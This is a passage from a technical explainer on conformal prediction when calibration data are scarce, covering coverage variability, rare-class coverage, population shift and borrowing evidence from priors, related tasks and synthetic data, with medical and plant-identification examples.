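This assumes that the method ignores the order of the calibration cases and uses no random numbers. With eight cases, a hospital could list every disease for a randomly chosen tenth of its patients and use the worst calibration score as the threshold for the rest. The average coverage would be exactly 90%, but the length of a patient's list would depend partly on a random draw.

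Splitting the data also leaves few cases for training and calibration, and a version called *full* conformal prediction avoids the split. For each possible disease, developers add the new patient to the labelled cases as if that were the diagnosis, retrain the model on all of them, and compute everyone's score. They keep the disease unless the new patient's score is among the worst. This uses all the labelled cases for both training and calibration, but the model has to be retrained for every candidate disease. The minimum number of cases needed for a given coverage level also stays the same. With twelve labelled cases, full conformal prediction can give 92% coverage (12/13), but for 95% it has to list every possible disease.

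Older statistical methods can work with fewer cases by making stronger assumptions. Ordinary linear regression, for instance, gives prediction intervals from a handful of cases if the errors follow a bell curve. If they don't, the stated coverage may be wrong, and a handful of cases is too few to tell whether it is.

### Why one calibration set can be unlucky

The guarantee is an average over patients, so coverage can still be poor within a rare disease (see the next section). It is also an average over calibration sets. If a thousand hospitals each calibrated the same model on ten of their own patients, the prediction sets would contain the correct answer for about 91% of new patients across all the hospitals. But some hospitals would happen to draw ten easy cases, set their thresholds too low, and miss the correct answer far more often. Kladny and colleagues argue that this makes the usual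 guarantee misleading in medicine, because it describes what would happen if a hospital repeatedly recalibrated on fresh cases. In practice, a hospital calibrates once, or rarely, and applies the same threshold to every later patient.

For a single patient at a hospital chosen at random, 91% is still the right figure. But each hospital applies one threshold to all its patients, so if that threshold is too low by chance, it is too low for all of them. Where outcomes seldom become known, the error may go unnoticed.

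If scores are continuous and cases are independent, the spread between hospitals follows an exact law. Replace each calibration score with the share of all patients whose score would be lower. These shares are spread evenly between 0 and 1, whatever the model and whatever the disease. The true coverage of a threshold is the share of patients who score at or below it, so it behaves like the k-th lowest of n random numbers between 0 and 1. Such a number follows a *Beta distribution*, a standard family of distributions for quantities between 0 and 1:

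coverage ~ Beta(k, n + 1 − k).

Its mean is k/(n + 1), the same average as before.

With ten calibration patients and a = 0.1, the threshold is the highest of their ten scores. The true coverage is below 85% only if all ten come from the 85% of patients with the lowest scores, which has a probability of 0.85¹⁰, or about 20%. The same calculation gives an 11% chance that coverage is below 80%.

| Calibration cases | Rank of the threshold (k) | Average coverage | Chance that true coverage is below 90% | Chance that it is below 85% |
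|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 90.9% | 35% | 20% |
| 30 | 28 | 90.3% | 41% | 15% |
| 50 | 46 | 90.2% | 43% | 11% |
| 100 | 91 | 90.1% | 45% | 5.5% |
| 200 | 181 | 90.0% | 47% | 1.5% |

As the number of calibration cases grows, the chance that coverage falls below 90% rises towards one half, because the method targets 90% and coverage can land on either side of it. The shortfalls get smaller, but slowly. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (Ramos, Graziadei and Cabezas, 2026) uses 30 cases as its example and notes that coverage still has a 4% chance of being below 80%. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend about 1,000 calibration cases, with which coverage will typically be between 88% and 92%. Most rare diseases have far fewer than 1,000 known patients.

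To test the effect, Kladny and colleagues trained a classifier on 10,000 images of colon tissue to recognise nine tissue types, two of them associated with cancer. They then calibrated it many times for 90% coverage, using sets of 10, 50 or 200 images, and measured the coverage of each calibration on separate images. Average coverage was above 90% for all three sizes, as the theory requires. But 19% of the ten-image sets gave coverage below 85%, close to the 20% the Beta law predicts. Such shortfalls became very rare only with 200 images.

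The close match is reassuring, but it shows little about colon tissue in particular, since the same law applies to every model and disease. The test was also easier than clinical use would be, because the researchers took their calibration and test images from the same collection, which made exchangeability close to guaranteed. A hospital whose new patients differ from its calibration patients has that problem in addition to the risk of an unlucky calibration set.

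Small calibration sets also make the length of the lists unpredictable. With 9 to 18 cases, the threshold for 90% coverage is the worst score, so it depends on a single patient. If the model gave that patient's true disease a probability of 12%, later lists will be short. If it gave 0.1%, they will include every disease with at least that probability, which could be dozens.

### A stricter threshold

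A hospital that calibrates once needs a statement about the threshold it actually uses. Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets*, show how to get one. They work on fast approximations of engineering simulations, where each calibration case can be costly to compute. Their method asks for two numbers: a minimum acceptable coverage c, and a confidence 1 − δ that the coverage will be at least c. It then uses the Beta law to find the lowest rank k for which

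P(coverage ≥ c) ≥ 1 − δ.

The rest of the algorithm stays the same. With 100 calibration cases, for example, the ordinary threshold for 90% coverage is the 91st smallest score. A hospital that wants to be 95% sure of at least 90% coverage has to use the 96th.

The highest threshold available is the worst calibration score, and its coverage is below c with probability cⁿ. If cⁿ is more than δ, no threshold meets the requirement. *Conformal Tradeoffs* (Zwart, 2026) gives a similar correction as an algorithm that reports such requests as infeasible. For 95% confidence, cⁿ must be at most 0.05, which is the equation for a clean record from the first section. This threshold covers all n calibration cases, so they too form a clean record, and the limit on the error rate becomes a limit on the share of new cases that the sets will miss.

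| Coverage | Cases needed for this average | Cases needed to be 95% sure of it |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 14 |
| 90% | 9 | 29 |
| 95% | 19 | 59 |
| 99% | 99 | 299 |

Being sure that a particular threshold reaches the target coverage therefore takes about three times as many cases as reaching that coverage on average. The rare diseases that Orphanet documents by case counts have an average of 38 known patients. If a hospital used all 38 for calibration, it could be 95% sure of 90% coverage, but not of 95% coverage.

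Kladny and colleagues doubt that guarantees for a single calibration set are of much use unless the set is very large. With the ordinary threshold they are right, because all it can support with small sets is a weak statement. A hospital that has calibrated for 90% coverage on 50 cases can be 95% sure only that its true coverage is at least 83%. A stricter threshold makes the statement stronger, and the price is longer lists of diseases. (Kladny and colleagues exempt some related methods from their criticism, among them Learn-then-Test, which the section on selective prediction covers.)

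### What the stricter threshold costs

To be 95% sure of at least 90% coverage, a hospital has to aim for a higher average coverage. That average is 97% with 29 calibration cases, 95% with 100, and about 91.5% with 1,000. The extra coverage comes from raising the threshold to include answers that the ordinary threshold would have excluded. The number of added answers depends on the model, and may be close to zero if the model clearly separates the true disease from the others.

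Zwart measured the downside on Tox21, a collection of laboratory results on whether chemicals are active in twelve toxicity tests. Few of the chemicals are active, so each test had on average only 46 to 235 active calibration cases. The only possible answers are active and inactive, so a set that contains both doesn't tell the user which is correct. Zwart set a target of 90% coverage with 90% confidence and repeated the experiment on 100 random splits of the data.

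| Threshold | How often coverage fell below 90% | Average answers per set | Sets with a single answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 30.5% | 1.41 | 52% |
| Corrected with the Beta law | 6.8% | 1.54 | 40% |
| Older, more cautious correction | 0.5% | 1.78 | 22% |

The Beta correction brought the failures below the 10% that Zwart had allowed, but it left about 12 more chemicals in every 100 without a definite answer. That increase seems moderate, but with only two possible answers, the prediction sets had little room to grow. In a diagnostic system that chooses among thousands of diseases, they could grow much more. The older correction, which does not use the exact law, was more cautious than necessary and left only 22% of the sets with a single answer.

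Even a good threshold can give low coverage over a short period, because the next hundred patients are also a sample. Zwart simulated this with 100 calibration cases followed by 100 new ones. With the ordinary threshold, coverage among the new cases fell below 90% in 41% of the simulations. A correction for chance variation in both the calibration cases and the new ones used the 95th score as the threshold, which reduced that share to just under 10%, as intended.

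When the lists get too long to be useful, Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues suggest accepting a lower minimum coverage or a lower confidence. A hospital with only twelve calibration cases has to do one or the other. If it uses the worst of the twelve scores as its threshold, it can be 95% sure of at least 78% coverage, or 72% sure of at least 90%. The average coverage of such a threshold is 92%, but a doctor who hears only that figure will expect more from the lists than twelve cases can support.

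## Coverage for rare classes and changed populations

A hospital can calibrate correctly and still fail almost every patient with a rare disease. Conformal prediction guarantees *marginal coverage*, which averages over all patients. If p(y) is the share of patients who have disease y, then

marginal coverage = Σ_y p(y) × coverage(y),

where coverage(y), the *class-conditional coverage*, is how often the set contains y for patients who have y. If a disease makes up 1% of cases, sets that never include it lose at most one percentage point. The hospital still reaches 90% overall as long as the sets contain the right disease for 90.9% of the other patients.

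Plant identification has the same problem and offers far more data for experiments. Ding, Fermanian and Salmon (2025), in *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification*, used Pl@ntNet-300K, which has photos of 1,081 plant species, and iNaturalist-2018, which has photos of 8,142 plant and animal species. Rare species have only a handful of photos. On Pl@ntNet, ordinary conformal sets with a 90% target contained the right species for 90.7% of photos and listed 1.57 species on average. But for 421 of the 1,081 species, the sets contained the right species for at most half of the photos.

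The model tends to give rare species low probabilities even when they are the right answer, so a single threshold for all species removes them first. *Conformal Prediction Meets Long-tail Classification* (Liu, Huang and Ong, 2025) found the same pattern in general image collections, with coverage above the target for common classes and below it for rare ones. Ding and colleagues point out that users of an identification app often just confirm one of its suggestions. If the app never suggests a rare species, it gains few new labelled photos of that species for training, which can make the problem worse.

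The figures for single species are rough because 69% of the Pl@ntNet species had fewer than ten test photos. Ding and colleagues therefore repeated the experiments on smaller versions of both collections with 100 test photos per species, and the averages over species were similar.

### A separate threshold for each class

The obvious remedy is to calibrate each class separately. The threshold for disease y then comes only from the n_y calibration patients who have y. The ranking argument from the previous section applies within each disease, so each disease has coverage of at least 1 − a.

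Separate thresholds for each class work well when every class has plenty of cases. In *Confidence-based prediction of antibiotic resistance at the patient level*, Inda-Díaz, Johnning and colleagues (2026) predicted whether bacteria from a patient's blood would resist antibiotics that the laboratory had not yet tested. They set separate thresholds for resistant and susceptible bacteria because mistaking a resistant infection for a susceptible one can lead to treatment with a useless drug. With about 98,000 to 286,000 calibration results for each of three bacterial species and a target error rate of 10%, the measured rates averaged between 9.3% and 10.1% for both kinds of error. The researchers split one European dataset at random, so they did not test the method on a changed population.

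When each class has its own threshold, the minimum sample sizes from the previous section apply to each class. A disease with fewer than nine calibration patients can't have a finite threshold for 90% coverage, so it goes on every patient's list. If developers use six of the twelve known patients for training and six for calibration, the disease will be listed even for patients with an unrelated condition, such as a broken arm. One such disease does little harm, but thousands of them make the lists useless. In experiments by Ding and colleagues, class-wise sets contained an average of 780 of the 1,081 Pl@ntNet species and 7,430 of the 8,142 iNaturalist species.

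### Between one threshold and thousands

*Clustering* lets similar classes share a threshold. If three diseases have four calibration patients each and the model's scores are distributed similarly for all three, developers can pool the twelve patients. But they need enough patients with each disease to see how its scores are distributed. The clustering method that Ding, Ryan Tibshirani and others published in 2023 gives a class the ordinary threshold if it has too few cases to assign to a cluster. On Pl@ntNet, clustering did no better than ordinary conformal prediction.

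A *prevalence-adjusted* score needs no extra cases. It divides the model's probability for a disease by the share of patients who have that disease, and the set includes y when

p(y | x) / p(y) ≥ t.

Suppose a model gives a patient a 20% probability of flu, which 10% of patients have, and a 0.5% probability of Fabry disease, which 0.01% have. Dividing the model's probability by the disease's prevalence gives 2 for flu and 50 for Fabry disease, so Fabry disease goes on the list first. This ratio measures how much the patient's record has raised the probability of each disease. Developers then choose the threshold t by ordinary conformal calibration, which keeps the marginal coverage guarantee.

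Ding and colleagues derived this score from a different target, *macro-coverage*, the average of the class-conditional coverages with every class counted equally:

macro-coverage = (1/K) × Σ_y coverage(y),

where K is the number of classes. They prove that if the probabilities are correct, no other sets of the same average size have higher macro-coverage. For a rare disease the probabilities may be far off, and dividing by a tiny prevalence magnifies the error. If the model had given Fabry disease 0.05% instead of 0.5%, the ratio would have been 5, and developers have few cases from which to learn which figure is better.

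Liu and colleagues propose a related adjustment that makes it harder for common classes to enter the set when the model ranks them low. On one version of the ImageNet photo collection, it cut the coverage gap between common and rare classes from 2.2 to 1.1 points and made the sets slightly smaller. It too guarantees only marginal coverage.

*Interpolated thresholds* lie between the ordinary threshold q and the class-wise threshold q_y:

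threshold for y = τ × q_y + (1 − τ) × q,

where τ is a weight between 0 and 1. If the score is one minus the model's probability, an infinite q_y can be replaced by 1, the highest possible score. In the previous section's example of a hospital with ten calibration patients, a disease needed a probability of at least 12% to enter the set, which is a threshold of 0.88. For a disease with too few calibration patients, τ = 0.9 gives a threshold of 0.988 and lowers the required probability to 1.2%. With τ = 0.99, it is 0.12%.

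In theory, marginal coverage is only guaranteed to be at least 1 − 2a. A set can miss the true disease only if the score exceeds q or q_y, and each of these happens at most a fraction a of the time. For a 90% target, the guarantee is therefore only 80%, although coverage in the experiments was at least 90%.

The table compares the methods at a 90% target. A species is "poorly covered" if the sets included it for at most half of its test photos.

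| Method | Pl@ntNet: species per set | Pl@ntNet: poorly covered species | Pl@ntNet: macro-coverage | iNaturalist: species per set | iNaturalist: poorly covered species | iNaturalist: macro-coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.57 | 38.9% | 52.5% | 10.9 | 5.8% | 84.9% |
| Class-wise | 780 | 0% | 97.6% | 7,430 | 0% | 99.2% |
| Clustered | 1.57 | 39.8% | 51.3% | 8.4 | 5.9% | 84.5% |
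| Prevalence-adjusted | 2.57 | 16.7% | 75.5% | 11.3 | 4.2% | 87.5% |
| Interpolated, τ = 0.9 | 2.24 | 24.8% | 67.1% | 16.8 | 3.4% | 89.1% |
| Interpolated, τ very close to 1 | 7.58 | 9.8% | 85.6% | 55.8 | 1.0% | 94.7% |

On Pl@ntNet, the prevalence-adjusted score cut the number of poorly covered species from 421 to 180 while adding one species per set. That is a very good trade-off for most users. Interpolation can reduce the number further, but it produces longer lists that someone has to check.

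Neither method reliably covers the very rarest species. *Abeliophyllum distichum*, an endangered shrub, has four example photos. Ordinary and prevalence-adjusted sets never included it when it was the right answer. Class-wise sets always did, but they also included about 783 other species.

### Guaranteeing the average over classes

The prevalence-adjusted score is designed for high macro-coverage but doesn't guarantee any particular level. Bhattacharyya, Ding and Barber (2026), in *Conformal prediction with macro-coverage guarantees*, show how to guarantee a chosen level by reweighting the calibration cases. Every class gets the same total weight, 1/K, split equally among its calibration cases, so a class with one case counts as much as a class with a thousand. The threshold is the lowest score for which the cases scoring at or below it hold at least 1 − a of the total weight.

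With few cases this falls slightly short, and the guarantee is

macro-coverage ≥ 1 − a − max_y 1/(K × n_y),

where the maximum is over classes with at least one calibration case. To reach the full target, developers subtract this correction from a before they compute the threshold. With 330 classes, it is at most 0.3 percentage points, even if some class has only one case. With ten diseases, one of which has a single calibration patient, it is ten points, the whole error allowance for a 90% target. The method therefore suits problems with many classes, where one badly estimated class barely affects the average.

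Classes with no calibration cases are a bigger problem because their weight counts as if their scores were infinite. If that weight exceeds the allowed error, the set contains every possible answer. In the full Pl@ntNet experiment, 105 of the 1,081 species (9.7%) had no calibration photos. With a macro-coverage target of 95%, the set would therefore contain all 1,081 species for every photo, and a target of 90% would be only just feasible. Under the theory, developers can give such classes less weight after seeing how many calibration cases each class has, but the guarantee doesn't cover a class with zero weight.

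Bhattacharyya and colleagues tested the method on the smaller versions of the two collections, with 330 and 857 species. On the iNaturalist version, with a target of 90%, the method combined with the prevalence-adjusted score reached a macro-coverage of 90.1%. Its sets averaged 7.5 species, compared with 206 for class-wise sets. On the Pl@ntNet version, with a target of 95%, its sets averaged 4.4 species, compared with 263 for class-wise sets. Both versions exclude species with 100 or fewer photos, so the results show the method works for moderately rare classes.

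Developers can also weight classes unequally. In one experiment, the 33 rarest Pl@ntNet species counted ten times as much as the others. Ordinary prediction sets reached only 66% weighted average coverage, while the label-weighted method reached the 90% target.

Macro-coverage is still an average across classes. With 1,081 species, prediction sets could leave out 108 of them every time and still have a macro-coverage of 90%. A hospital that must never overlook a particular disease needs a coverage guarantee for that disease alone, which requires enough patients who have it.

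### Why no method can promise coverage for every patient

A doctor would like an even stronger promise, that the list is 90% reliable for patients exactly like the one in the room. Statisticians have known for over a decade that this is impossible without further assumptions. Tibshirani and colleagues, who include Rina Foygel Barber, give a short proof that also covers a finite list of answers. Suppose a method guarantees coverage of 1 − a for every possible patient record, whatever the population, assuming only that patients are independent draws from it. Then for any record so detailed that the chance of seeing it twice is zero, the average size of the set is at least

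(1 − a) × the number of possible answers.

For the 3,727 diseases on which RaDaR was tested, a 90% guarantee would require an average list of at least 3,354 diseases. A method that ignores the patient, listing every disease 90% of the time and none otherwise, would meet the same guarantee with the same average list length.

This follows from comparing the real world with an imagined one that differs only for patients with one exact record. In the real world, nearly all of these patients have the same disease. In the imagined one, each of the 3,727 diseases is equally likely, so covering 90% of these patients requires a prediction set that includes 90% of the diseases on average. The calibration data almost certainly contain no patient with that record, so the method gets the same data in both worlds, and its prediction sets must be just as long in the real one.

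Weaker guarantees are still possible. Coverage can hold on average over all patients, within a disease, or within any group the hospital defines beforehand, such as children under five, if the group has enough calibration cases. Stronger assumptions can also give the right coverage for every input. Linear regression's prediction intervals have this property if its assumptions hold, because the assumed formula connects each patient to all the others.

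### When the population changes

Every guarantee so far assumes that new patients come from the same population as the calibration patients. Class-wise thresholds can still keep their coverage under some population changes. If a disease becomes more common but patients who have it look the same as before, coverage for that disease stays the same, because its threshold depends only on patients who have it. Marginal coverage can change, because it depends on how common each disease is.

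The mix of patients can also change in other ways, such as age. *Weighted conformal prediction*, a method from 2019, corrects for this by giving more weight to the calibration patients who resemble the new population. The weight of a patient with record x is

w(x) = (frequency of x in the new population) / (frequency of x in the old population).

The threshold is the lowest score q for which

Σ_{i: s_i ≤ q} w(x_i) ≥ (1 − a) × (Σ_i w(x_i) + w(x_new)).

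If all weights are 1, this is ordinary conformal prediction. The weighted method assumes that only the mix of records has changed (*covariate shift*). A patient with a given record must have the same chance of each disease in both populations.

The two populations must also overlap. Suppose a hospital's calibration set has 90 adults and 10 children, matching its usual patient mix, and the hospital wants to use the system at a clinic where half the patients are children. Each child gets a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5 and each adult a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, so the ten children make up half of the total weight of 100. A new child adds a weight of 5, which is assigned to an infinite score. This is 4.8% of the new total of 105, and because it is below 10%, 90% coverage remains possible.

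If only 2% of the old population and the calibration set were children, each child would have a weight of 25. A new child would then account for 25 of a total weight of 125, or 20%. This exceeds the 10% of cases that 90% coverage allows to be missed, so the prediction set would have to contain every disease. If the old population had no children, calculating the weight would require dividing by zero, and reweighting adults cannot show how the model's scores behave for children.

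In practice, developers have to estimate the weights, often by training a classifier to tell the two populations apart. If the classifier gives a record a probability r of coming from the new population, the record's weight is proportional to r/(1 − r). Extreme weights make the threshold unstable, so developers often cap them, but this reduces the influence of the old cases that most resemble the new population.

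### A test on pancreatic cancer

Yasar, Yagin and colleagues (2026) tested these corrections on data from real patients in *A Generalizable and Interpretable Framework for Molecular Subtype Classification*. They trained models on gene activity in 140 tumours from one collection to distinguish two subtypes of pancreatic cancer, which differ in prognosis and response to chemotherapy. They then tested the models on 150 tumours from another collection. The model they used for conformal prediction still ranked tumours well in the new collection, with an AUROC of 94%.

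Coverage transferred much less well. The researchers aimed for 95% with four conformal procedures. Class-wise calibration and a weighted version of it both reached 84.7%. A procedure that reuses cases through cross-validation reached 78.0%, and *conformal risk control*, used here with one threshold for both subtypes, reached 85.3%. Nearly every prediction set contained a single subtype, so coverage was close to the model's accuracy.

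The researchers attribute the shortfall mainly to differences between the two collections, but the calibration set was also very small, with 21 tumours, nine of them of the less common subtype. A class-wise guarantee of 95% requires at least 19 tumours of each subtype, so it would not have held even without any shift between the collections.

They tried a larger calibration set from the first collection and then a set from the second, to distinguish between the two explanations. The table shows the coverage of the class-wise procedure, with the share of undecided cases in brackets. A case counts as undecided if its prediction set contains both subtypes or neither.

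| Calibration set | Target 95% | Target 90% | Target 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 tumours, first collection | 84.7% (0.7%) | 84.7% (0.7%) | 84.7% (0.7%) |
| 70 tumours, first collection | 93.3% (20%) | 82.0% (8%) | 76.7% (17%) |
| 37 tumours, second collection | 98.4% (61%) | 97.3% (50%) | 89.3% (7%) |

With 70 tumours, coverage was close to the 95% target but missed the 90% target by eight points, more than chance would usually produce. The gaps at the other two targets are small enough to be chance. The results support the researchers' explanation, but less firmly than they state it, because this row comes from a single calibration set and 150 test patients.

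Weighting may have failed because the records in the two collections differed little. A classifier using only the genes that define the subtypes could barely tell the collections apart (AUROC 58%). If the records look alike and coverage still drops, the relation between records and subtypes may have changed, and weights based on the records can't correct for that. The second collection also had more borderline tumours, for which the two subtype scores were close.

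Recalibrating on tumours from the second collection, without retraining the model, raised coverage above every target level. At the 95% target, however, recalibration left 61% of cases undecided. Yasar and colleagues recommend recalibrating at each new site and accepting a target of 80–90%, with experts reviewing the undecided cases.

Recalibrating on local cases is sensible for a cancer that a large hospital sees often. For a disease with twelve known patients worldwide, a new site will usually have no local cases to recalibrate on, so it has to rely on evidence from other diseases, other hospitals or synthetic patients.

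## Borrowing evidence from related cases, simulations and prior knowledge

Outside evidence can make an estimate from a dozen cases more precise, but only if it applies to the disease in question. As the first section showed, a system that is right about all twelve known patients could still have an error rate of up to 22%. If the developers also know that the system errs on about 5% of patients with similar diseases, and they count that knowledge as equal to 20 patients, the limit falls to 9%, as if the system had diagnosed another 19 patients without a mistake. This reduction comes entirely from assuming that the new disease resembles the others, and twelve patients are too few to test that assumption well.

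### A prior from related diseases

In *Bayesian* statistics, researchers state how plausible they find each possible answer before they see the new data (the *prior*), and then update it. A *hierarchical* model takes the prior from related cases. Suppose doctors have tried a drug in several related diseases. On average 60% of patients responded, and the rate varied between diseases with a standard deviation of 10.7 percentage points. The model treats the response rate θ_j of each disease j as a draw from one common distribution:

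θ_j ~ Beta(a, b).

If that distribution has mean m and standard deviation s, then a + b = m(1 − m)/s² − 1. Here a + b is 20, which gives Beta(12, 8). This prior has the same weight as data from 20 patients, 12 of whom responded.

Now five patients with the new disease take the drug and three respond. Adding these counts to the prior gives Beta(12 + 3, 8 + 2). The table compares this result with those from a nearly empty prior and from a misleading prior, based on related diseases in which only 20% of patients responded.

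| Prior | Estimated response rate after 3 of 5 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly empty, Beta(1, 1) | 57% | 22–88% |
| Well matched, Beta(12, 8) | 60% | 41–78% |
| Misleading, Beta(4, 16) | 28% | 13–47% |

The well-matched prior nearly halves the interval's width. The misleading prior produces an interval that excludes the 60% response rate seen in the actual patients. That interval is also slightly narrower than the one from the well-matched prior, so readers can't detect the problem from its width.

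The strength of the prior depends on how much response rates differ among the related diseases. If they had varied by 20 points, a + b would be 5, and the prior would carry only as much weight as five patients, even if each disease had thousands. Estimating this variation takes a fair number of related diseases, and with three or four the estimate is largely a guess.

The model also assumes that the diseases are exchangeable, meaning nobody has a reason beforehand to expect a better response in one than in another. In *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gives a counterexample. If a cancer drug attacks a particular molecule, patients whose tumours have that molecule should respond better than patients whose tumours don't.

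### Thresholds learned from other tasks

Prediction sets can borrow too. Fisch, Schuster and colleagues (2021), in *Few-shot Conformal Prediction with Auxiliary Tasks*, introduced a way to calibrate on other *tasks*. In medicine, a task could be telling ten particular diseases apart. Many such tasks have plenty of patients, while the new one has only a few per disease. The method has three steps:

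1. On some of the well-documented tasks, train one model to score answers after seeing a few examples, and another to predict from those examples where the threshold should be.
2. On the remaining well-documented tasks, measure how far the predicted thresholds are off, and choose a correction Λ that makes average coverage right.
3. On the new task, predict the threshold from the few examples and add Λ.

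With l tasks in the second step, Λ is the smallest number for which

(1/(l + 1)) × Σ_i F_i(q_i + Λ) ≥ 1 − a,

where q_i is the predicted threshold for task i, and F_i(q) is the share of its cases whose true answer scores at most q. This is ordinary conformal calibration with tasks in place of patients. Since F_i can't exceed 1, a 95% target needs at least 19 calibration tasks, however many cases each one has.

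In one experiment, a model had to sort photos into ten unfamiliar categories after seeing 16 labelled photos of each. Ordinary conformal prediction needs at least 19 examples per category for 95% coverage within each category, so it listed all ten categories as possible answers. With borrowed evidence, it listed an average of 3.8 and still reached 95% coverage. In a similar test on sentences, borrowing cut the average from 10 answers to 1.65. The reductions were smaller at a 90% target, where 16 examples are enough. The average fell from 4.2 to 2.9 answers for photos and from 1.8 to 1.4 for sentences.

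The guarantee is an average over tasks, so sets that contain the truth for every case in 19 tasks and for none in the twentieth still average 95%. The new task must also resemble a random draw from the same collection as the others. Fisch and colleagues drew the new tasks and the others from one pool, so their experiments met this condition almost by design. A disease that doctors overlooked for decades because it behaves unlike related diseases probably doesn't meet it.

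### Synthetic cases with a safety limit

Bashari, Lotan and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic-Powered Predictive Inference*, borrow from artificial cases, with a guarantee that holds even if those cases are worthless. Their method, SPI, computes a threshold from a large synthetic set and uses the real scores to limit it:

threshold = max(min(synthetic threshold, upper real score), lower real score).

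The two limits are real scores at particular ranks. The method chooses those ranks by estimating where each real score would probably rank among the synthetic ones if both kinds of data followed the same distribution. With 15 real cases, 1,000 synthetic ones and a 95% target, the lower limit is the worst real score and there is no upper limit. The worst of 15 scores gives an average coverage of 15/16, or 93.75%, so bad synthetic data can't push it any lower.

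The researchers tested SPI on 30 kinds of photo, with 15 real photos of each kind and 1,000 from an image generator. The table shows coverage and the average number of answers per set.

| Photo | Synthetic only, 95% target | Real only, 95% target | SPI, 95% target | Real only, 90% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American robin | 90.5%, 1.8 | 100%, 30 | 95.4%, 3.3 | 94.5%, 3.2 |
| Golden retriever | 88.8%, 3.3 | 100%, 30 | 94.9%, 5.3 | 94.1%, 5.0 |
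| Admiral (a butterfly) | 0.6%, 3.6 | 100%, 30 | 93.6%, 5.8 | 93.6%, 5.6 |

Treating the synthetic photos as real was unsafe, with coverage of 57% for Siberian huskies and almost zero for the admiral, a butterfly. The researchers gave the generator only the class name, so it may well have produced naval officers instead. SPI kept coverage near 94% for both classes.

Most of the drop from 30 answers to about five comes from accepting a guarantee of 93.75% instead of 95%, which doesn't require any synthetic photos. With a 90% target, ordinary conformal prediction also uses the worst of the 15 real scores, and its results are nearly the same as SPI's at 95%.

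At a 90% target, the synthetic photos had a larger effect. For coral fungus, prediction sets shrank from 2.9 answers to 2.1, while coverage stayed at about 93%. For the robin, they shrank from 3.2 to 1.9, but coverage fell to 86.5%, and the guaranteed minimum at this target is 81%. These minimums are also averages over calibration sets, so coverage with a particular set can be lower. For example, if the threshold is the worst of 15 real scores, there is a 21% chance that its true coverage is below 90%.

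*General Synthetic-Powered Inference* (2025) extends the approach to hypothesis tests. Two other methods use borrowed data to improve the scores but set the final threshold with real local cases. *How Synthetic Labels Improve Conformal Prediction* (2026) corrects synthetic labels using cases that have both a real and a synthetic label, then uses them to help a model learn which cases are hard. This made prediction sets consistently smaller on eight benchmarks. *Enhanced localized conformal prediction with imperfect auxiliary information* (2026) explains that the final step should use local data because pooling the two sources can break exchangeability, and with it the coverage guarantee. Since the threshold depends on local cases, both methods still need the usual minimum number of them.

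*Valid Inference with Synthetic Data via Task Exchangeability* (2026) instead measures how far synthetic data differed from the truth on earlier tasks and allows for a similar gap on the new one. This works only if the new task is comparable to the earlier ones, an assumption Fisch and colleagues also make. Simulated expert labels and simulated storms, which later sections cover, raise the same problem.

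### A Bayesian reading of conformal prediction

Snell and Griffiths (2025), in *Conformal Prediction as Bayesian Quadrature*, show that conformal prediction has a Bayesian interpretation that doesn't depend on any particular prior. Give each calibration case a loss, such as the share of a patient's diseases that the set misses, and sort the n losses from lowest to highest. They divide the range of possible losses into n + 1 intervals. Nobody knows what share of future patients falls into each interval, but if the calibration cases are independent draws from the same population, every way of dividing the patients among the intervals is equally likely. Assuming the worst loss within each interval gives a cautious figure for the average future loss:

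L⁺ = Σ U_i × ℓ_(i), for i from 1 to n + 1,

where U_i is the random share in interval i, ℓ_(i) is the i-th lowest loss, and the last loss is the largest possible one.

Requiring only the mean of L⁺ to meet the target gives the ordinary conformal threshold. Snell and Griffiths instead require L⁺ itself to meet the target with 95% probability. For ordinary coverage, this gives the same stricter threshold as the Beta law in the section on small calibration sets. Their method also works for graded losses, which is new.

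In a simulation with ten calibration cases and a target loss of 40%, the ordinary method exceeded the target in 21% of 10,000 trials and the proposed method in 0.1%. The proposed method's rate was far below the 5% allowed because it guards against every possible prior. With 1,000 calibration photos, the two methods exceeded the target in 44% and 5% of trials, and the proposed method's answer sets were only slightly larger (3.04 answers against 2.93). The method requires new cases to come from the same population as the calibration cases. *Weighted Bayesian Conformal Prediction* (2026) starts from this limit.

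This approach uses no outside evidence, so it makes the uncertainty from twelve cases clearer without reducing it. Developers who have real prior knowledge can build it into the score, as *Conformal Bayesian Computation* (2021) does with hierarchical models. According to *The Interplay between Bayesian Inference and Conformal Prediction* (2025), the conformal step then maintains coverage even if the Bayesian model is wrong, and good prior knowledge makes the prediction sets smaller. A misleading prior in the score makes the sets larger, whereas in the drug example it made the answer wrong. *Robust Bayes-Assisted Conformal Prediction* (2026) keeps the sets from growing as much by using a score that drops the prior when the data conflict with it. In simulations, the benefit was largest when calibration cases were few or noisy.

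### What drug regulators accept

Drug regulators must decide when borrowed evidence is good enough to act on. The FDA's January 2026 guidance on Bayesian methods is a non-binding draft, published for public comment. It covers trials of medicines, but its questions about borrowed data apply equally to a diagnostic system.

According to the FDA, companies have proposed priors based on outside data mostly for trials in children and in rare diseases. One proposed trial, in a form of epilepsy with myoclonic-atonic seizures, would use a hierarchical model to borrow from earlier trials of the same drug in other types of epilepsy. In 2022 the FDA approved Rebyota, a treatment that prevents a gut infection from returning, based on a main trial that formally included data from an earlier one. Both trials tested the same product for the same infection, which makes this a much easier case than borrowing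 from one disease to another.

Drug trials normally limit the chance of declaring a useless drug effective to 2.5%. The FDA accepts that this rule may not suit trials that borrow outside evidence. Such a trial can instead succeed if the probability of a sufficient benefit, given the prior and the new data, is high enough. Because the result then depends heavily on the prior, the FDA wants companies to set rules in advance for choosing sources, consider unfavourable studies too, and simulate what would happen if the prior were wrong. Ji (2026), in *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials*, similarly reads the FDA's draft more as a demand for justification than as simple permission to use Bayesian methods.

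The FDA also asks for the prior's *effective sample size*, the number of patients it counts for. In the drug example this is 20, compared with only five real patients. In the draft, the FDA warns of an extreme case in trials for children, where adult results used at full weight would often meet the criterion for success before any child had taken the drug.

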